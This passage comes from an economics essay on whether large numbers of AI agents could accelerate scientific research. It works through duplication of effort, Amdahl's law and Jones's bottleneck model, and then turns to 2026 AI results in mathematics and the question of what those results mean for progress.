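A field a hundred times larger therefore produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. If papers stand in for researchers, that corresponds to a duplication parameter, λ, of about 0.4. Most of the gain comes early, and going from 10,000 papers to 100,000 multiplies the number by only 1.7. This is evidence of heavy crowding, but not of a standstill. It is weaker evidence than the two migrations, because nothing outside these fields caused them to grow. Chu and Evans find that size still matters after controlling for time, but they can't rule out other causes.

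The same pressures have appeared more recently in computer science. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million papers published since 1990. Its index of how unevenly the field divides its attention among topics stayed flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The index then rose 27% in eight years. Reviewers' confidence in their judgments of submitted papers fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

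Lu and colleagues argue that a successful approach depletes the variety of ideas that would have produced the next one. They may be right, but AI advanced very quickly during the years when attention narrowed, so the harm has not yet appeared in that field. The fall in reviewers' confidence is a more immediate concern. Agents that write papers would add to reviewers' workload unless other agents or automatic checks could take over some of the reviewing.

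### What ten times as many researchers would do

These findings give rough predictions when combined with the idea production function introduced earlier, in which S researchers make knowledge A grow at the rate α · S^λ · A^(−β).

If λ is 0.5, close to the rough figure from Chu and Evans's data, ten times as many researchers raise the immediate rate of discovery by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The average researcher then contributes about a third as much as before, and a tenfold rise in discovery would take a hundred times as many researchers.

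The long-run effect depends on the difficulty parameter, β, as well. Suppose that the number of researchers rises tenfold once and stays there, that λ is 1, and that β is 3.1, the value that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy as a whole. The calculation is easier with A^β than with A. In percentage terms A^β grows β times as fast as A, so its increase per year is

β · A^β · (α · S · A^(−β)) = αβS

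The two powers of A cancel, which means that A^β rises by the same amount every year as long as S is constant. If A₀ is the starting level of knowledge, then after t years:

- without the extra researchers, A^β = A₀^β + αβS · t
- with ten times as many, A^β = A₀^β + 10 · αβS · t

Over time, the starting level of A matters less, and A^β with the extra researchers approaches ten times what it would have been without them. A therefore approaches 10^(1/β) times its level without them, or about 2.1 times if β is 3.1.

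So a permanent tenfold increase in researchers eventually leaves knowledge only about twice as high as it would otherwise have been. The gain is also slow. If knowledge was growing by 1% a year beforehand, it is 44% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 83% higher after fifty.

With the β of about 0.2 worked out earlier for computer chips, the same increase would eventually multiply transistor density by 10^5, which is nearly 17 extra doublings, if physics allowed it. A field's β can therefore matter far more than whether it gets five or ten times as many researchers.

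Duplication matters less in the long run than it first appears. The eventual gain from ten times as many researchers is 10^(λ/β), and historical growth is mainly evidence of the ratio λ/β, not of λ or β separately. If λ is 0.5, the same history implies a β of about 1.55, and the eventual gain is still a factor of 2.1. But the gain takes longer to arrive, and the lead after ten years is 18% instead of 44%.

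The number of agents may also keep growing rather than increase only once. If agents could do everything researchers do, and their number grew 3.4-fold a year, in line with Epoch's forecast for computing capacity, then with λ at 1 and β at 3.1 knowledge would eventually grow by 3.4^(1/3.1) − 1, or about 48% a year. The result is this high partly because the equation assumes that nothing else runs short.

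### Whether agents resemble extra people

Agents have some clear advantages over additional people, such as being able to search more literature than any specialist reads. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. As Borjas and Doran recount, Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. An agent might well have found those reports in a routine search, but it would have helped less with knowledge that Soviet scientists had never written down.

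Agents can also share a result as soon as one of them has it, whereas the German chemists' knowledge took decades to have its full effect. Agents can change subject easily too. Lu and colleagues found that mid-career researchers were the most likely to move into AI, while people late in their careers rarely retrained.

Broad reading matters because many new ideas combine existing ones from distant fields. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first images were blurred. Scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early screening. Agrawal and colleagues think the main promise of AI in science is searching through huge numbers of possible combinations. They cite a search of chemical compounds that identified a candidate antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a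 particularly troublesome bacterium.

Whether firms would use AI for such distant combinations depends partly on competition. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Very different ideas are harder to combine, but success brings a bigger advance and a more valuable monopoly, which lasts until a rival produces something better. AI makes distant combinations easier but also speeds up rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner. Under certain conditions, firms combine more distant ideas as AI takes over the first research tasks, then turn to small, safe improvements once it has taken over enough tasks. The model is purely theoretical, and a public laboratory that doesn't depend on monopoly profits might not behave this way.

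Evidence on how AI affects what scientists study is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. Other work finds that scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics.

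The greatest weakness of copies of an AI model is that they are so alike. They start from the same weights and tend to try the same things, unlike human chemists, who have had different teachers and have different hunches. If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten copies would succeed 99.9% of the time. But the METR tasks on which GPT-5 averaged about 50% included many that it never solved, and even ten million copies would fail on those.

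Shared errors also limit what copies can learn from one another's opinions. If n copies estimate how promising an experiment is, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges, and adding more copies never raises this above ten. Human experts also make correlated errors, since they read the same textbooks, and nobody has established that 0.1 is the right figure for either group.

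Laboratories can reduce the problem by using several models or by assigning each copy a different approach. An organisation that ran all the copies could also record what each had tried and so avoid much of the duplication that occurs between competing human teams. Rival companies would have little reason to share such records, even if their agents were copies of the same model and likely to pursue the same ideas.

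## Why unautomated research tasks limit the gain

Agents would speed up only the parts of research that they can do, even if they never duplicated one another's work. If a project has ten sequential, day-long steps and agents make nine of them instant, the project takes one day instead of ten. Running more copies of the agents doesn't shorten it further.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. If a fraction p of the work becomes m times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

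1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

In the ten-step project, p is 0.9. If agents do their nine steps 10 times as fast as people, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. If they work 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would make it only 10 times as fast. If agents also took over half of the last step, that maximum would rise to 20.

The fraction p measures time, not the number of steps. If the tenth step lasts ten days instead of one, the project takes 19 days without agents and 10 with them, so automating nine of the ten steps less than doubles its speed. Some long steps involve hardly any work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that an American committee met to discuss the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' public notice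 of such meetings. Agents can't shorten a notice period by working faster.

### A model of research with many tasks

A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that people stay on the same tasks, but Jones includes it in his 2025 model of AI in research. A research team has a fixed budget and many tasks to complete. These tasks differ greatly between fields. An economist who uses confidential American census records has to obtain approval, learn how the databases work, write code and get the results cleared for release. Someone developing a cancer drug has to identify a harmful mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people.

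Machines, which here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do some of these tasks, and people do the rest. The team uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. This is similar to the cost test for agents described earlier.

The speed of progress then depends on how many of the tasks machines perform (the automation share), how productive machines are at those tasks, and how badly a shortage of one task's output holds back the rest. The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), measures the last of these. It determines what kind of average the team's output is:

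output = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the amount the team gets done on a single task. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and brilliant work on one task fully makes up for poor work on another. If θ is −1, it gives the harmonic average, which stays close to the lowest values. Suppose two tasks matter equally and r is 1 for both. If r then rises to a million for one of them, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic average stays below 2.

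The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures the same property on a different scale. Since σ = 1/(1 − θ), a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones treats Amdahl's law as a case where θ is −1 because it also combines the speeds of a system's parts as a harmonic average.

### The limit with infinitely productive machines

Jones's model gives a simple formula for the most that better machines can achieve. If they become infinitely productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

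(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here ρ (rho) is the share of current human tasks that people still do after the change, and s is the machines' share of research spending before it. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones usually sets s to 1/3. When θ is −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2.

The exponent of −2 means that the team gains twice over. Suppose AI takes over no further human tasks, so ρ is 1. Machine tasks make up a third of the cost, and in the model they also cause a third of the delay. Removing that third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The team also stops paying for machine work and spends its whole budget on people, which buys 1.5 times as much human labour. Together the two effects multiply progress by 2.25. The same reasoning applies when AI takes over some of the human tasks:

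| Human tasks that AI takes over | Part of the original cost that remains | Maximum gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| 25% | 1/2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 90% | 1/15 | 15 × 15 = 225 |

Amdahl's law gives only the first number in each multiplication. The second depends on moving people and money to the remaining tasks. In the 90% case, the team has to do fifteen times as much of the remaining human work. Existing researchers could do ten times as much of it by giving up their other tasks, and the money the team used to spend on machines could pay for 50% more people.

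Both assumptions are doubtful in a field where experts are scarce. A laboratory's programmers may not be able to examine tissue samples once agents have taken over the programming. Jones also takes wages as fixed, because research is only about 3% of the economy, but Goolsbee's findings suggest that a rush to hire one kind of specialist would mostly raise that specialist's pay. If nobody else can help with the remaining tasks, the maximum gain in the 90% case is 15 instead of 225. The larger number leaves out part of the labour constraint that agents are supposed to relax.

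### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Real machines are not infinitely productive. For machines that become m times as productive, Jones derives the gain as

(m^(−b) · s · (1 − ρ(1 − g))/g + ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)

where g is the share of tasks that machines perform at the start. With g at 1/2, as in Jones's examples, and s and θ as before, the formula gives these gains:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
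|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If AI takes over no new tasks, making machines 100 times as productive only doubles the rate of progress. By then, machine tasks cost so little that improving them further saves almost nothing. Automating another human task saves more because it replaces expensive human work with cheap machine work. If AI takes over every task, the limit disappears and the gain rises in proportion to machine productivity, m.

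However, the gain depends on how productive machines are as well as how many tasks they can do. Machines that took over every human task but were no more productive than today's would raise progress by only 2.25 times. A machine that barely passes the cost test saves almost nothing, however many tasks it can do.

If the same money runs twice as many useful copies of a model, m doubles for the tasks they do. But ρ falls only if the copies can do something that machines couldn't do before, such as finish a longer project or run an experiment. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses". If θ is −1 and people still have to do more than half of the current human tasks, even an unlimited number of AI geniuses can't make research ten times as fast. If AI takes over 60% of those tasks, a tenfold gain requires machines that are roughly 100 times as productive, and at 80% they need to be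 only about 10 times as productive.

The limit is lower still if only some of the machines are AI. Much of laboratories' non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials, electricity and instruments. If AI does half of the machine tasks and none of the human ones, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by only 44%.

All these multiples describe the initial effect of better machines. If ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, some of the acceleration will later fade, as it does after a one-time increase in researchers.

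### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results are very sensitive to θ. When AI takes over half of the human tasks, the maximum gain is 9 if θ is −1, but 27 if θ is −0.5 and about 5 if θ is −2. Jones's main evidence for −1 is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and concluded that it is below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1.

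Those estimates come from differences between researchers, not between their machines. Jones acknowledges this but thinks the same principles apply to AI, which seems a large step. A weak team member can hold back a team by making errors that colleagues have to find and correct, which is a different problem from having unlimited data analysis but too few experiments. The study supports the idea that research has bottlenecks, but it only loosely indicates how strong they will be for AI.

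Jones's other evidence comes from tools that already far outperform people. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He also doubts that AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures, has sped up drug design as a whole by very much. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in comments on Jones's paper, describes a similar pattern in particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

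These examples are good evidence that speeding up a single task doesn't transform a field. They are less informative about agents, because even with faster arithmetic, people still had to choose the questions, design the studies and interpret the results. In the model's terms, computers greatly increased m while ρ stayed high. Agents that took over some of the thinking would also reduce ρ, and the gain could then be large even with θ at −1.

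Bottlenecks are probably strongest where a single mistake ruins the result, as in the earlier example of five tasks in a row. Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, an average that makes such mistakes look less serious than they are. Teams can respond by giving each task to whoever does it most reliably and by adding checks. Jones therefore thinks that AI's ability to check its own work may be critical, since otherwise each automated task could create a new task for a human.

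Jones suggests a better way to estimate θ, which is to divide a research project into tasks, deliberately vary the quality of the work on each one, and record the effect on the final result. Existing benchmarks already supply some of the groundwork. For example, PaperBench splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. The best AI system could do 21% of them when Jones wrote in September 2025. That figure is now old, and it measures the automation share rather than θ, which would require the experiment to estimate.

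### Whether research can adapt to the bottleneck

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much more from additional cognitive labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that advanced AI is likely to bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929. The forecast assumes that AI cognitive labour will keep growing much faster than human cognitive labour after catching up with it.

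They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to gain most, because researchers can advance these fields through reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would gain less because they need slow or expensive experiments. Jones expects roughly the same ranking and disagrees mainly about how large the gains would be.

A simple equation helps to locate it. Suppose that research effort depends on cognitive labour, C, and on physical inputs such as equipment, K, and that cognitive labour has a weight of 0.7:

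research effort = C^0.7 · K^0.3

The weight is only an illustration. A hundred times as much cognitive labour, with the same equipment, then gives 100^0.7, or about 25 times as much research effort. Another hundredfold increase multiplies effort by 25 again, and this never stops. An equation of this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has a σ of exactly 1. With the same weights but a lower σ, the results look very different:

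| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from 100 times the cognitive labour | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 19 | about 51,000 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 3.26 | 3.33 |

If progress is proportional to research effort, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold increase in research effort. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour achieves this if σ is above about 0.73. If σ is 0.5, which corresponds to Jones's θ of −1, no increase in cognitive labour is enough.

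The table assumes that the laboratory keeps the same equipment. If it can spend what it saves on thinking to buy more physical capacity, the limit at a σ of 0.5 rises from 3.3 to about 11, which makes a tenfold gain just possible. The limit rises because the laboratory gains from both the automated thinking and the added capacity, as in Jones's examples. So two people who agree on σ could still disagree about the forecast if they disagree about whether money can quickly buy more of what is scarce. It can usually buy more laboratory benches, but not a second large particle accelerator within a few years.

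Researchers can also replace some physical work with analysis. A chemist who has almost free analysis might simulate a thousand compounds and make only the ten most promising, instead of making a hundred with less preparation. Existing estimates of σ come from research organised when analysis was expensive, so they may be too low for laboratories that have had time to adapt.

Economics and particle physics have had decades to reorganise around cheap computing, but people still do much of the important work. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however well the researchers chose the drug, although better choices would mean fewer failed trials. Over only ten years, a σ well below 1 seems the safer assumption for experimental fields, because their equipment, buildings and rules change slowly. This slow change matters much less in fields that need hardly any equipment.

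### Estimates for individual fields

In November 2026, Anthropic published estimates of what these limits could mean for particular fields. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), of which Jones is a lead author, combines a study of how researchers use the company's Claude models with an economic model of faster research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives its estimates of how far scientific output could rise with an unchanged research budget:

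| Field | Widespread use of current AI abilities | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

These numbers come from a model's assumptions, and nobody has observed gains of this size across a field. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, current AI used to its full potential would handle 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If those hours fell to zero, Amdahl's law would give gains of 1.37 to 2.08 times. That is very close to the range from chemistry to statistics in the table, so the table's estimates depend mostly on the estimated shares of hours.

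Those shares come from a data set called SciNet, which divides research in 34 fields into 7,262 tasks. As PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) explains, SciNet's creators built it with a language model and checked it against thousands of papers and published laboratory protocols. A language model also rated how well AI could in theory perform each task. These ratings could easily miss the unwritten parts of a scientist's job, which would make the estimated gains too high. Anthropic also sells the models whose potential it is estimating.

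SciNet estimates that 63% of researchers' working time goes to teaching, reviewing and other duties outside their own research. If agents halved that time and researchers spent all the time saved on research, their research hours would rise by about 87%. That is almost as large as the estimated gain in computer science, and it would not require agents to do any research. But universities might give researchers more students instead, which would reduce the gain.

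The much larger scenario assumes that AI can do all the non-physical work in a research project. Researchers in laboratory fields such as biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which people would still have to do. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum gain is 2.5 times if people can't do more physical work than they do now. Anthropic's estimate of three to four times is higher, probably because a constant budget lets the laboratory move money from thinking to bench work.

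Even a gain of three to four times may be optimistic, because the model does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials. A chemist who runs three times as many experiments needs more reagents and more time on shared instruments. The model also leaves out much of the effect of hypothesis quality. Better hypotheses would raise the gain by making each experiment more useful, while many weak ones would lower it by wasting scarce laboratory time. Robots could have a larger effect than either. If they took over half of the physical work, the simple Amdahl limit would rise from 2.5 to 5.

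In computational fields, the estimate of 15 to 16 times probably depends much more on what AI costs. If Anthropic's model works like the one in Jones's earlier paper, the gain in a field with no physical tasks has no fixed limit once AI can do all the work, and it rises with the amount of work that a dollar of computing buys. Cheaper or more capable models would then raise the estimate for mathematics or statistics almost in proportion, but would do little for a chemistry laboratory whose staff still had to run experiments by hand.

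## Mathematics and theoretical computer science, where thinking is nearly the only input

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. A shortage of experts is therefore more likely to limit progress here than in other fields, and Anthropic's model accordingly predicts gains about four times as large for computer science and statistics as for chemistry. In 2026, AI companies ran something close to a test of the copying argument.

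### Four thousand problems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly 9% led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service.

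If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole list took about 12,000 hours of work. One copy working without a break would have needed about 16 months, while 4,000 copies working in parallel could have finished in about three hours.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more within a day (Grossman, *Mathslopapocalypse*, 2026). Seventeen out of 722 is a low number, but nobody could have read much of the collection by then.

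The work was cheap, even allowing for failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average, based on the nine problems with usable data. If every attempt costs that much and 9.3% succeed, each success costs about $1,200. Translating the proof into a form that a computer can check adds about $940, on Binder's figures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the ten results it announced in August, some of them in circuit complexity and lattice-based cryptography, took about $2,000 of tokens in total.

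Binder takes the human equivalent to be at least one paper's worth of effort, or 0.37 years of full-time research. At $50 an hour, the wage of the cheaper engineer in the earlier example, that comes to about $37,000. The agent would still be cheaper if its cost were ten times as high. (The comparison leaves out the mathematicians' own failed attempts, which would make them look more expensive.)

Public models can do some of this too. Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, asked Claude which problems on a published list in algebraic combinatorics looked most suitable for an autonomous run, then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on three of them. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), he reports that the models "solved" two within a couple of hours, while he mostly contributed variations on "Keep going!". He put "solved" in quotation marks because he had not checked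 the proofs, but he would probably have told a journal editor that the papers were worth refereeing.

### A third of the best-known problems

Nobody may have seriously attempted many of the four thousand problems, so Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers indexed by zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

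| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Historically, about 1% of the problems in Binder's data were solved each year. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) estimated a similar rate from a different list, conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It found that about half remain unproved after 100 years, which corresponds to 0.7% solved a year. At the pace of the last six months, half of the top 300 problems would be solved in about a year. That pace may not last, since the problems still open could be the harder ones.

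Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The AI results therefore look fairly ordinary in this respect, despite a suspicion in the summer that language models are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Counting mentions is an imperfect measure of importance. A question without a settled name is hard to find in an index, and a fashionable problem can outrank a deeper one. The ranking also doesn't seem to track difficulty, because people solved the ten most-mentioned problems at about the same yearly rate as those ranked 101 to 300. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tries to judge importance directly by having language models compare problems in pairs, but warns that the result is not an expert consensus.

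Both rankings also cover only questions that somebody has already written down, and leave out the new definitions, theories and questions that make up a large part of mathematics. Acceleration is harder to measure when these are included. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an assessment from August, judged that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery. It noted that the number of new preprints had doubled in some areas in under a year, but found it difficult to judge their value.

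### An example from geometry

In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the count to stay below n raised to that power once n is large enough. The disproof showed that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large arrangements whose count exceeds n raised to that power.

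The model used existing mathematical tools, which apparently had not been applied to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

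Outside experts then cleaned up the argument and wrote reflections on it. They thought the result would have been less convincing without that work. One of them, Thomas Bloom, wrote that people still play a vital role in digesting and improving such a proof and exploring its consequences. So the search for the counterexample took little human labour, but the work that followed needed some of the scarcest experts in the field.

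### What a proof checker removes

Much of that later work used to be checking that every step was right. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can take over this checking. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof in Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A sign error like those that invalidated OpenAI's three manuscripts would make the check fail. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of its October proofs and promised to add more.

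Binder's figures suggest that formalising a proof costs more than eight times as much as finding it, contrary to the usual expectation that checking is easier. Even so, formalising all 722 papers at $940 each would cost only about $680,000, although the proofs that OpenAI had not yet formalised may be harder.

Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. A mathematician still has to compare that statement with the question people had in mind. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a question may be true for a trivial reason. Sometimes the original question is unclear as well. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of the ones Erdős had stated ambiguously (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Bloom's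 site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those had been solved years earlier without the site recording it.

It can't determine whether a result matters either. Epoch AI relied on the opinions of mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, to sort the unsolved problems in its benchmark by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), told of a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI had solved and tried to read the paper. He said it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". A specialist once told Grossman that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. So few people can study only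 a limited number of new papers, even if Lean has verified the proofs.

### Whether a solved problem is progress

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, reproduced in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they argue that solving a problem is a tool for gaining understanding and a proxy for having gained it. A famous problem is valuable because whoever solves it has usually found a new idea or method. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the idea until graduate students can learn it, which may take decades. If companies optimise for the number of problems solved, that number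 may stop being evidence that anybody has understood more.

The medallists also worry that if agents solve all the accessible problems, fewer students will become experts, because students learn to do research by struggling with such problems. Anderson likewise describes lists of open problems as targets for graduate students and postdocs. Agents could therefore worsen the shortage of experts they are meant to relieve, although the shortage would matter less if agents could do the experts' work.

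More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed, arguing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI system's output, as it sometimes does with human work.

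A solution can also be useful even if nobody understands the proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is true. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models, those theorems were immediately known to hold without that condition. Binder makes the related point that a proved theorem stays proved.

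The AI proofs can also contain creative ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems deeply creative. Both solutions used a favourite technique of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics, although he thought the two problems "could not be farther apart". Agrawal and colleagues hoped AI would find such combinations of distant ideas, and people can learn from them if they have time to read the proofs.

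The medallists seem right that a count of solved problems overstates how much mathematics has advanced, but that doesn't make the solutions worthless. Their value should become clearer as other mathematicians or agents build on them.

Time to read and explain results is now the scarcer input. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to an event at Caltech for which Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. It argues that participants would produce results quickly and leave mathematicians to spend weeks or months verifying them, unpaid and uncredited. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can do some things in minutes that used to take hours. Under Amdahl's law, AI would produce this overall gain if it made a third of the work instant and left the rest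 unchanged. The rest includes choosing which theorems to try and reorganising the argument until it is clear. Dynomight notes that as long as "doing math" includes understanding it, there is a limit to how fast a person can go, though that limit may be far above today's speed.

In *The End of Mathematics*, the Toronto mathematician Litt (2026) imagines a worse outcome, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. Litt presents this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction.

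### More copies or a better model

The jump in solved problems came mostly from better models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten of Erdős's problems that, as Binder recalls, already had solutions in the literature. A year later one agent with one prompt could settle questions that had been open for decades. The world's computing capacity grew only a few-fold over that year, and nothing suggests that running the 2025 models more often would have produced the same results.

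The number of copies then determined how widely the better model could be used, which matters because experts had neglected some of the problems. According to Scientific American, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which sustains the reputation. He expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. If he is right, a lack of attention was holding those problems back, which is a labour constraint that running more copies relieves very well.

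OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is the main case of many copies of an AI agent working on one problem. In September, OpenAI proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. The question carries a million-dollar prize. The Next Web reports that the company used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or about 880,000 agent-hours. Binder puts the cost at $2.7 million, about 24,000 times the average for the nine ordinary problems. But the agents ran on a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), so the effect of the number of agents can't be separated from that of the model's quality.

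The same article reports that outside mathematicians, including Tristan Buckmaster, had unpublished research on related questions, and that the dispute over credit left others wondering whether they could safely use AI companies' tools on their own unpublished work. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its project began. If researchers share fewer half-finished ideas because of such worries, both people and agents will have less to build on.

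The roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI's model has no published result would make a better test. If each attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts per problem would solve about 62% of the list. If most of the unsolved problems instead need ideas the model lacks, nine more attempts would solve very few of them, and further progress would require a better model or a person.

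## AI research and software, where experiments need computing power

Agents can do much of the work of improving AI models because it consists largely of writing code, running it and interpreting the results. But researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. The main inputs to AI research are therefore the thinking and programming that people or agents do and the compute they use to test their ideas.

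Experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to training that did not directly affect a released model.

AI agents run on the same kind of hardware as AI experiments. An AI company that runs more agents may therefore have fewer chips left for experiments, whereas a museum that pays for an agent still has all its specimens. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

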